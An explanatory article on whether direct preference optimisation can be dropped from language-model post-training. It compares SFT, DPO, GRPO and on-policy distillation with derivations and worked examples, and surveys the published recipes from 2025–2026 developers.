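# Can direct preference optimisation be dropped from language-model post-training?

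## What do supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning each do?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". It is part of post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict general text. Before post-training, a model can continue a document but is not much good at answering questions or following instructions.

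Many openly published post-training recipes have three stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first trains the model to reproduce example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the second stage. The third is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a program or another model grades them. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, lists the same three as the usual components of a modern recipe. Since 2025, many developers have left out DPO, and it isn't obvious whether this makes their models worse.

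Lambert (2026) recounts in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern in March 2022. It used SFT on human demonstrations, then trained a separate model on human comparisons to score responses, then applied reinforcement learning against those scores. DPO appeared in May 2023 as a way to do the last two steps with less compute. According to Lambert in *Lecture 6*, it took until about that autumn for people to find data and settings that worked. Tülu 3, an open recipe from November 2024, used DPO as preparation for reinforcement learning, although DPO was invented to avoid it. In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning the central step.

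### Supervised fine-tuning

A prompt $x$ might be the word problem "A bakery makes 12 trays of 8 rolls and sells 70 rolls. How many are left?" An answer $y$ is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and $y_t$ is the token at position $t$. The model, with weights $\theta$, gives every possible answer a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens. The model, viewed as a probability distribution over answers, is called a policy.

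SFT needs a written solution to the problem. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $D$ is the set of prompts with their example answers, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over that set, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The loss is zero if the model gives every token of the example a probability of one, and it grows as those probabilities fall. Developers usually sum over the tokens of the answer only, as *WildTrace* notes, though *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes a set-up that counts the prompt's tokens too.

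SFT is imitation in a fairly exact sense. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, point out that minimising the SFT loss is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the demonstrator's distribution and the model's, which is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. After SFT the model is more likely to write "12 × 8 = 96, and 96 − 70 = 26", and to write it in the demonstrator's style. Nothing in the loss marks a solution that ends in 36 as wrong, so that solution becomes less likely only because probabilities must add up to one.

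Another model can write the examples instead of people. For the reasoning model in *Olmo 3* (2025), one of the most fully documented open recipes, the developers took maths prompts from existing collections, along with long reasoning traces written by another model, QwQ-32B. The 7-billion-parameter version was fine-tuned on about 2.27 million examples, a third of them from a single maths collection that repeats its prompts with different solutions.

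### DPO

For the second stage the bakery problem needs two answers and a mark saying which is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\,\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big), \qquad \text{where}\quad h_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

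The symbols, in order:

- $D$ is now a set of preference pairs, each a prompt $x$ with a chosen answer $y_w$ (it "wins") and a rejected answer $y_l$ (it "loses").
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the checkpoint from which the DPO stage starts.
- $h_\theta(x,y)$, the log-ratio, measures how much likelier answer $y$ has become since the stage began. It is zero at the start, positive if the answer has gained probability and negative if it has lost some.
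- $\beta$ is a positive number set by the developer. The larger it is, the smaller the shift in probabilities that satisfies the loss, so a large $\beta$ keeps the model near the reference.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

At the first step the model and the reference are identical, so both log-ratios are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is one half and the loss is about 0.69. As a made-up example, suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and, some way into training, the chosen answer's log-probability has risen by 4 and the rejected one's has fallen by 6. The difference is 10, the number inside $\sigma$ is 1, and the loss is down to about 0.31. The loss would be the same if the chosen answer's log-probability had *fallen* by 2 and the rejected one's by 12. The DPO loss falls whenever the gap between the two changes widens, so unlike the SFT loss, it can fall even while the chosen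 answer becomes less likely.

Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss by solving the reinforcement-learning objective, given below, for its best possible policy and putting the result into a standard model of how people choose between two options. The resulting loss needs no separate scoring model and no text generation during training, which is most of the reason DPO caught on.

In their outline, developers sample both answers from the model that SFT produced, and people then pick the better one. Current practice can differ. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the developers took the chosen answer from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, for 200,000 prompts. This method, called delta learning, relies on the difference in quality between the two models, so nobody has to judge the individual pairs. The smaller model may well get the bakery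 problem right, but its answer still goes into the dataset as "rejected". Such a pair favours the larger model's way of working over the smaller one's, but it doesn't favour 26 over 36. The non-reasoning version used a mixture, which *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports as 125,000 delta-learning pairs and another 125,000 judged by a GPT model.

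### Reinforcement learning

For the third stage the written solutions can go. The bakery problem needs only some way of grading whatever the model comes up with. The usual objective, to be maximised this time, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $D$ is a set of prompts and $r(x,y)$ is the reward, a number for how good answer $y$ is. The notation $y\sim\pi_\theta$ means that the answers come from the current version of the model being trained, which matters most for what follows. The second term penalises the model for moving away from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A learned reward is accurate only for text similar to its training data, and without a penalty the model may collapse onto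 a few high-scoring answers.

The reward can come from a reward model, which scores any answer. Developers train it on preference pairs with the loss $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$, which is the DPO loss with scores in place of log-ratios. The reward can also come from a checker, in which case the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The maths checker in *Olmo 3* tidies up the model's final answer, compares it with the known one using a symbolic-algebra library, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The correct answer, twenty-six rolls, therefore earns a 1 even if the reasoning is clumsy.

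A reward alone doesn't say how hard to push. A score of 1 on a problem the model always solves is no news, while the same score on a problem it nearly always fails is worth a lot. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, handles this by having the model answer the same prompt several times and grading each answer against the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

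$G$ is the number of answers, $r_i$ the reward of answer $i$, and $A_i$ its "advantage". If the model tries the bakery problem eight times and gets it right three times, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning* explains that this is the core of every policy-gradient method.

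The full GRPO objective wraps this in some machinery for keeping updates small:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the length of answer $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of its token $t$ under the current weights divided by the probability under the weights that generated it. Because of the clipping, once a token's probability has moved by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ in the favoured direction, moving it further does not improve the objective.

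Developers change the details freely. The Olmo 3 team dropped the KL penalty. It also dropped the division by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to prompts the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. The GRPO runs in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* also set the KL penalty to zero. So reinforcement learning in practice quite often omits the textbook penalty for moving away from the reference model, while DPO always has a reference model built in.

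If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. The Olmo 3 developers therefore filtered the problems for their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in advance, removing any that the model solved in more than five of eight attempts. They would almost certainly have removed the bakery problem. In the 7B run, generating answers also took roughly 14 times as much compute as learning from them, whereas DPO doesn't need to generate answers during training.

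### Three properties that people run together

People often describe DPO as "offline preference learning with a contrastive loss" and GRPO as its opposite on every count. This description combines three separate choices: whether to train offline, whether to learn from preferences, and which loss to use.

One difference between the methods is where the training answers come from and when they are collected. On-policy data are answers sampled from the current version of the model during training, while offline data are collected before training starts, often from other models. The distinction is not always clear. *DeepSeekMath* classes DPO as offline even when both answers come from the SFT model, because the model moves away from that starting point as it trains. Large reinforcement-learning runs are also rarely perfectly on-policy. For example, the Olmo 3 system swaps in new weights while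 the model is still generating an answer.

Another distinction is whether the signal is a comparison ("this one is better") or a score ("this one gets 0.8"). A reward model turns comparisons into scores, and anyone with scores can rank answers and pair them. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the form of the feedback and the choice between offline and online learning as separate dimensions of DPO itself.

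DPO's loss is contrastive, meaning that it is computed from the difference between a better and a worse answer, whereas SFT's is not. GRPO's is partly contrastive. It starts from individual scores but subtracts the group average, so worse answers are pushed down as better ones are pushed up. With a group of two, one right and one wrong, and no division by the standard deviation, the advantages are +½ and −½, which looks much like a preference pair. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) formalises this similarity by writing DPO in the same gradient formula as GRPO, with weights of opposite sign on the chosen and rejected answers.

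Methods exist for several of the combinations:

| Method | Who writes the answers | Signal | Contrastive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | people or other models, beforehand | none; every example counts as good | no |
| DPO on fixed pairs | other models or the SFT model, beforehand | comparison | yes |
| Online DPO | the model in training | comparison | yes |
| Online rejection sampling | the model in training | score; only correct answers are kept | no |
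| GRPO with a reward model | the model in training | score learned from comparisons | partly |
| GRPO with a checker | the model in training | score | partly |

Online DPO uses DPO's loss, but its data can be as on-policy as GRPO's. In *LaViDa-R1* (2026), for example, a model that handles both text and images produces several answers to a prompt, and the training procedure pairs the best with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on.

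### What "dropping DPO" could mean

With those properties apart, the question of whether DPO can go turns into three questions, and the answers need not agree.

A developer might drop the DPO loss but keep the preference pairs and use them to train a reward model for the reinforcement-learning stage, as in InstructGPT. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that DPO and its relatives solve the same problem as this older method "with literally the same data", so the developer would keep the same information and change only how it is used.

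Developers could drop the offline pairs but keep the DPO loss by having the model in training write both answers. Zeng and colleagues suggest this approach, online DPO, for cases where a fixed dataset no longer resembles what the model writes. If the DPO stage is weak because its data is outdated or was written by something other than the model being trained, online DPO would fix the problem and there would be no case for dropping the loss.

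The most drastic version drops all preference information and leaves only demonstrations and checkers. That may be fine for the bakery problem. It is harder to see how it would work for an example from Zeng and colleagues, a request for help replying to a professor about a late assignment. One reply is polite and another is rude, but no checker has a reference answer. Few recipes go this far. The reinforcement-learning stage in *Olmo 3* includes open-ended chat prompts, and a language model scores each answer between 0 and 1. Deleting the DPO stage from that recipe would remove the DPO loss and the offline pairs, but the reward would still include the language model's judgements of quality.

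## Who still runs a DPO stage, and who has dropped it?

Most developers of the strongest openly described models have already dropped the DPO stage, as imagined above for Olmo 3, and use the reinforcement-learning reward for any judgement of quality. The teams that still run DPO are mostly small and tend to build on other developers' models or distil from them.

Nathan Lambert and Finbarr Timbers, who both worked on Olmo 3 at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), reviewed post-training recipes one by one in *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, an Interconnects podcast episode with written notes. Their slides for the episode, *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (2026), are dated June 2026 and cover DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, Nemotron 3 Super and MAI-Thinking-1, among others. Nvidia, Xiaomi and DeepSeek describe further recipes in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), *Nemotron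 3 Ultra* (2026), *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Two teams that kept DPO give accounts in *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) and *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026).

Some of these recipes include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward comes from preferences. Several end with on-policy distillation, in which a model generates its own answers and learns to match the probabilities a teacher model gives to each token.

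| Model (developer) | Date | Order of stages | DPO stage? | Reason given for the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | Jan 2025 | short SFT → RL on reasoning → SFT on its own filtered answers → RL | no | RL drives the gains, SFT refines them |
| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | Nov 2025 | SFT → DPO → RL | yes | reasoning added to Ai2's existing recipe |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (Nvidia) | Dec 2025 | SFT → RL on many kinds of task at once → RLHF | no | Nvidia's first attempt to scale up RL |
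| MiMo-V2-Flash (Xiaomi) | Jan 2026 | SFT → RL on separate specialists → on-policy distillation | no | combine specialists without trading off their skills |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | Jan 2026 | SFT on text → RL on text and images | no | – |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | Feb 2026 | SFT → RL on reasoning → RL on tool use → general RL | no | – |
| Nemotron 3 Super (Nvidia) | 2026 | SFT → three rounds of RLVR → RL on software engineering → RLHF | no | – |
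| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | Apr 2026 | SFT and RL on separate specialists → on-policy distillation | no | – |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | June 2026 | SFT → RLVR → repeated on-policy distillation | no | broad ability plus specialisation |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft) | June 2026 | RL on three specialists → SFT on their answers → RL | no | – |
| Thomson (Thomson Reuters) | 2026 | further pre-training → DPO, twice → RL | yes | a cheaper start for RL; SFT damaged general ability |
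| Limite 1B (Paradigma) | 2026 | distillation → DPO → RL alternating with short SFT | yes | – |

The reasons given for the recipes without DPO are about scaling up reinforcement learning or combining specialists, and none of them is an argument against DPO.

DeepSeek left out the DPO stage a month before it released R1, which is usually treated as the dividing line. According to Interconnects, DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 went straight from SFT to GRPO. By contrast, for Llama 3, released that July, Meta ran six rounds of filtering with a reward model, SFT and DPO, with no online reinforcement learning. After R1, most other leading developers also dropped DPO.

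### Where the preferences went

Timbers observes in Interconnects that, starting with R1, DPO begins to disappear from the leading recipes, which instead build preferences into the reward, through a reward model or some other method.

The Xiaomi team, for instance, uses different rewards for different types of task. For maths, code and logic, programs and a language-model judge check the answer against a known solution. For helpfulness and safety, the judge scores each answer against a detailed rubric and reference answers. The polite and rude emails to the professor would therefore get different scores without anyone having to put them in a preference pair.

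For tasks that are hard to check, *DeepSeek-V4* replaces the conventional reward model, which needs a lot of human annotation, with the model being trained. That model reasons about an answer using a rubric before scoring it, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answering. The paper reports that a small but diverse set of human annotations is enough. A model that grades its own answers might overlook the same faults it missed when writing them, and the annotations are presumably there partly to limit this.

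Nvidia kept a more traditional arrangement for Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron 3 Super, with RLHF as the last reinforcement-learning stage. So most of these developers dropped DPO's loss and its fixed preference pairs, but they still train on human or model judgements of which answers are better.

### Multi-teacher on-policy distillation

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) spread faster in 2026 than any other post-training stage. It mostly replaced a single large reinforcement-learning run covering every domain at once, rather than DPO. For DeepSeek-V3.2, in December 2025, the developers trained six specialists with reinforcement learning, fine-tuned one model on their answers, and then ran GRPO on a mixture of all the domains. For V4, they replaced the mixed run entirely with on-policy distillation.

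Interconnects gives three reasons for the change. When a model trains on maths, code and tool use in the same run, gains in one domain eventually worsen performance in another. Specialist models are also easier to organise, because separate teams can work on them in parallel. Lambert emphasises this reason, and thinks a training recipe often reflects the structure of the organisation that produces it. Finally, researchers had published more about on-policy distillation and learned how to make it work.

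Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, had described the basic method with one teacher, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash introduced the version with many. The Xiaomi team begins with SFT. It then trains separate teachers with reinforcement learning, each on a domain such as search, coding, maths or safety. In the last stage a student model answers prompts itself, and each answer goes to the teacher for that domain. The teacher doesn't write anything. It computes how probable it would have found each token that the student wrote, and the advantage of token $t$ is

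$$\hat{A}_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student. The advantage is positive if the teacher finds the token likelier than the student did, negative if less likely, and zero if they agree.

Suppose the student, working on the bakery problem, has correctly written "96" but then writes a plus sign where it needs a minus. If the student gave the plus sign a probability of 0.30 and the maths teacher gives it 0.01, the advantage is log(0.01/0.30), or about −3.4, so training sharply lowers the probability of that one token. GRPO would give every token of the failed answer the same negative advantage, including the correct multiplication at the start. This is why *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) calls distillation far more sample-efficient than a reward that arrives only at the end.

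This update, averaged over the student's own answers, reduces the student's KL divergence from the teacher. By default the Xiaomi team also adds the advantage from an ordinary reward, so the student can learn that an answer was wrong even when the teacher would have made the same mistake.

In *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, the student finished ahead of the best teacher on eight of the twelve benchmarks and behind on four. On the AIME 2025 maths competition, it rose from 89.3% to 94.1%, just above the best teacher's 93.9%. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, it rose from 67.8% to 73.4%, against the teacher's 74.2%. It also finished behind on creative writing, where its score fell from 90.1 to 86.2. Its score for hard open-ended prompts rose from 50.0 to 54.1, so there is no clear pattern on the kind of task where preferences matter most.

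Other developers have varied almost every part of the method:

- DeepSeek used more than ten teachers for V4 and compared probabilities over the whole vocabulary, as *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes. The formula above looks only at the token that the student actually wrote.
- The Solar Open 2 team merged twelve specialists with distillation as the entire training objective and no added reward.
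- The developers of *Micius-Flash* (2026) went from SFT to distillation from four teachers. They compared only the teacher's 32 likeliest tokens individually, and measured the KL divergence in the opposite direction.
- Nvidia ran two rounds for Nemotron 3 Ultra. For the later models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), it gave Super a distillation stage after reinforcement learning and Lightning none. It also found that some benchmark scores peaked within a few steps and then declined.

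Lambert also lists OpenAI's latest GPT models as trained with MOPD. But Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and MAI-Thinking-1 were trained with neither MOPD nor DPO, which is another sign that MOPD didn't simply replace DPO.

MOPD has a weakness that bears on the case for DPO, which is that it seems to work poorly when the teacher's writing is too different from the student's, even if the teacher is a better model. *MOPD* (2026) reports replacing a maths teacher that shared the student's origins with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a stronger outside model. Training became progressively unstable, and with one form of the loss it collapsed after about 18 steps. Nvidia had a similar problem with Nemotron 3 Ultra. In a passage that Lambert reads out in Interconnects, its developers say they could not simply merge teachers trained with very different pipelines. They suspect that different SFT data gave the student and teacher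 different reasoning patterns, so the student's answers were unfamiliar to the teacher and its feedback became unreliable.

### Lambert's mismatch hypothesis

Lambert's explanation for the disappearance of DPO starts from the same kind of mismatch. The answers on which Ai2 fine-tuned Olmo 3 came largely from Qwen and DeepSeek models, and they are a long way from what Ai2's base model would have written. SFT on them helps a great deal but leaves what he calls rough edges, and DPO then cleans these up. A lab that uses its own models to write its SFT answers has a smaller gap to close, so it gets less out of a DPO stage. (He also guesses that the resulting models are more robust outside the training distribution.)

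He offers this as a hypothesis, and several recipes fit it. Xiaomi used its own specialised models to write the answers for MiMo-V2-Flash's SFT stage, and DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 partly on filtered answers from earlier versions of the model. Neither developer used DPO. Prignano and colleagues did use DPO, after first training Limite 1B, a small model for mathematics, on 5.5 million solutions by another model, VibeThinker-3B. Their DPO stage ran for just 140 updates of 128 pairs each, with the pairs taken from the maths part of Olmo 3's preference data. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a handbook for people with one or a few GPUs, includes a similar recipe for a web-browsing agent, with SFT on data converted from Claude's behaviour, followed by DPO and then a relative of GRPO.

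For Thomson, Chen and colleagues started from Qwen models that had already been through post-training, trained them on another 200 billion tokens of curated text, and ran no separate SFT stage. The extra pre-training weakened existing skills, and part of the first DPO stage is meant to restore them. But the main reason they give for using DPO is efficiency. Reinforcement learning can teach a model its own name or the right output format only once the model happens to produce the right behaviour, while fixed preference pairs specify that behaviour directly. They chose DPO over SFT as the preparatory stage because plain SFT quickly degraded general ability in their setting.

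The team also uses pairs for purposes that have little to do with mismatch. In the second DPO stage, both answers in a pair continue from the same point in a research task. In one type of pair, the rejected continuation answers immediately, without searching, and often cites sources that don't exist, while the chosen one calls a search tool first. Because the team builds the pairs in advance, it can use a judge that would be too expensive to run inside a reinforcement-learning loop. The team also adds an SFT term to the DPO loss, with a separate weight for each dataset. This term trains on the chosen answer to stop its probability from falling along with the rejected one's.

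Nvidia's models also fit the hypothesis poorly, for a different reason. Lambert recalled that the company had used DPO on its smaller Nemotron models and guessed that Ultra would skip it, because by then Nvidia was generating its SFT data with more on-policy methods. He was right about Ultra, but Nemotron 3 Nano, the small model in the family, came out six months earlier and has no DPO stage either. Nvidia's data may have improved at every size by then, or the company may just have put its effort into reinforcement learning.

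The hypothesis also doesn't obviously explain why training on Olmo 3's delta-learning pairs would help. Qwen models wrote both answers in each pair, so if the trouble with SFT is that it trains a model on text it didn't write, these pairs would seem to have the same problem. They could still help if the useful signal lies in the difference between the two answers rather than in the chosen answer itself. Lambert doesn't spell out such a mechanism, though he says he finds it remarkable that a preference loss can improve even maths and code.

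Another explanation fits most of the same cases. Labs that generate their own SFT data can usually also afford enormous reinforcement-learning runs. If those runs make DPO unnecessary, the pattern across recipes would be the same even if the origin of the SFT data made no difference. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to fine-tune one copy of a base model on its own lab's answers and another on outsiders' answers, give both the same reinforcement learning, and see whether DPO helps the second copy more.

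### The fashion objection

Lambert expects DPO to keep working, and to be a good use of compute, for a team that is trying to get a first recipe working and taking gains where it can. He also says in Interconnects that "people that use DPO will be looked down upon", which is a reputational reason to avoid it rather than a technical one.

Timbers suspects that preference tuning is undervalued and that some of the recent changes owe more to fashion than to careful ablations (experiments that remove one component and measure the difference). He cites Nemotron 3 Super, whose developers kept a traditional RLHF stage even though that had also gone out of fashion. He says they saw "pretty massive gains" from it.

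Nvidia's gains from RLHF are evidence that preference information is still valuable, which is a narrower claim than the one he needs. They don't support DPO's loss or its fixed pairs, because Nvidia got them by using preferences in reinforcement learning, which is how most labs have managed without DPO. Both men also helped build the best-known recipe that kept the DPO stage, so they are likely to have some sympathy for it.

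Timbers gives a better example of how loosely tested these choices can be, though in another context. The Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 teams both change the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, during reinforcement learning, but one team recommends lowering it over time and the other recommends raising it. Either the best schedule depends on details that nobody has identified, or at least one team built a leading model with the wrong schedule. A team could likewise build a leading model despite making the wrong choice about a DPO stage.

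### Why a missing stage is weak evidence

Nine of the twelve recipes in the table have no DPO stage, but they are far from independent tests. Three of the nine models are Nvidia's and two are DeepSeek's. Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Nvidia all cite the same Thinking Machines work on distillation, and Nvidia also cites Xiaomi's. When labs read each other's reports this closely, one early decision can spread to many recipes without anyone rechecking it.

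Much else in post-training changed at the same time. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) compares the GPU-hours that developers spent on reinforcement learning with those spent on pre-training the same model. The ratio was about 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and more than 170% for Beam, which Reflection released in October 2026. For Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, released a month later, Lambert estimates about 400%. (GPU-hours overstate reinforcement learning's share of the computation, because it spends much of its time generating text.) Recipes from 2026 also use different SFT data and often a set of specialist teachers, so when one is better than a recipe from 2024, dropping DPO may have helped, hurt or made no difference.

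Developers may leave out a useful stage because it isn't worth the effort. Someone has to build the preference pairs, tune the settings and check that nothing else got worse, and a large lab may get more from spending those weeks on new reinforcement-learning tasks. A stage that saves some reinforcement learning is worth a lot more to a team with less compute. Chen and colleagues never had more than 368 GPUs available at once, while Reflection used about 10,500 for Beam's reinforcement learning alone.

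Published recipes are also incomplete. Lambert warns in Interconnects that labs choose how to present their work, and that two recipes may be more alike than their descriptions suggest. This matters more now that developers assemble final models from specialist teachers, because a one-line description of how a dozen teachers were trained could easily omit a preference stage in one of them.

The same caution applies to the recipes that kept DPO. Lambert says that Ai2 ported reasoning into its existing recipe, and that rebuilding around R1's approach would have had a higher ceiling. He describes the project as pushing against the limits of what Ai2 could organise. So Olmo 3 has a DPO stage partly because Tülu 3 had one. Experiments that compare the same model with and without the stage, as the Olmo 3 team ran, are much better evidence of its value than choices made through inertia at Ai2 or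 imitation elsewhere.

The recipes show that developers can build very strong models without a separate DPO stage, so the stage isn't necessary at that scale and with that much reinforcement learning. It could still improve such a model, or make an equally good one cheaper to train.

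## What does a contrastive loss add to imitation?

SFT can only make a model write more like the examples it gets. A contrastive loss such as DPO's also makes the worse of two answers less likely, so a pair can be useful even if neither answer is worth imitating. But the loss controls only the gap between the two answers, so the probability it removes can move to other answers that nobody intended to make more likely.

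### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual reinforcement-learning objective. For a single prompt $x$, with the KL penalty written out as an average log-ratio, the quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\,r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

The best policy is the reference model with each answer reweighted according to its reward:

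$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The normalising constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Writing the objective in terms of $\pi_r$ gives $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)+\beta\log Z(x)$. The policy doesn't affect $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when $\pi=\pi_r$.

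Suppose the reference model solves the bakery problem three times in eight, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. With $\beta=0.5$, the formula multiplies the weight of each right answer by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, and the best policy is right about 82% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, it is right more than 99.9% of the time.

For a real language model, nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues avoid having to. They take logarithms and solve for the reward:

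$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

DPO then assumes that people choose between answers according to the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels, leaving only log-ratios, which are easy to compute. Replacing $\pi_r$ with the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, and maximising the probability of the recorded preferences gives the DPO loss, in which $\beta$ times the model's own log-ratio replaces a reward model's score.

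The derivation is less useful for delta-learning pairs like those for Olmo 3, where nobody chose between the answers and the larger model's answer is always treated as the preferred one. The loss for such a pair keeps falling as the gap grows and reaches zero only when the gap is infinite, so it sets no sensible stopping point. In practice, developers stop early. *Olmo 3* reports training for one epoch (a single pass through the data) and tuning the dataset size, because more pairs did not always give a better model.

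### The gradient: two pushes and a weight

The gradient shows what DPO does to the model at each step. With $h_\theta$ for the log-ratio, as before, it is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(x,y_l)-h_\theta(x,y_w)]\big)}_{\text{weight}}\Big(\underbrace{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}_{\text{push chosen up}}-\underbrace{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}_{\text{push rejected down}}\Big)\Big]$$

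The upward push is the SFT gradient on the chosen answer, and the downward push is the SFT gradient on the rejected answer with its sign reversed. The weight starts at one half, rises towards one if the model's log-ratios rank the pair the wrong way round, and falls towards zero as the model separates the pair correctly. DPO therefore gives the most weight to pairs that the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

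The weight also explains why long reasoning answers need a smaller $\beta$. Log-ratios add up over tokens, so a difference of 13 that might be substantial for a short reply is small for a ten-thousand-token answer. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* uses values between 0.001 and 0.1 for long reasoning, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.2.

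The pushes cancel wherever the two answers agree. Suppose both answers to the bakery problem begin "12 × 8 = 96", followed by a minus sign in the chosen answer and a plus sign in the rejected one. The shared opening has the same probability in both, so it drops out of the gradient and training acts only on what comes after. SFT on the chosen answer would train on every token, including any quirks of whoever wrote it. If another model wrote both answers, some of its quirks will appear in both and largely cancel. This may be one reason pairs written by Qwen models could help Olmo 3 even if imitating Qwen's text had stopped helping.

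### How the chosen answer can become less likely

Take $\beta=0.1$, and suppose that training moves the chosen answer's log-probability from −40 to −42 and the rejected one's from −45 to −60. The log-ratios are −2 and −15, which differ by 13. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives 1.3, and $-\log\sigma(1.3)$ is about 0.241, so the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.241. The weight on this pair has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.21. Judging by the loss, training is going well. But the chosen answer is now about seven times less likely than it was at the start. (The rejected one is about three million times less likely.)

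If both answers lost probability, other answers must have gained it. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement, in which the loss goes down while the chosen answers become less likely on average. They call it benign if the probability goes to answers about as good as the chosen one, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

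Both kinds appeared even when Razin and colleagues trained models with DPO on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement and had one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but other spellings of "yes" replaced it. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose.

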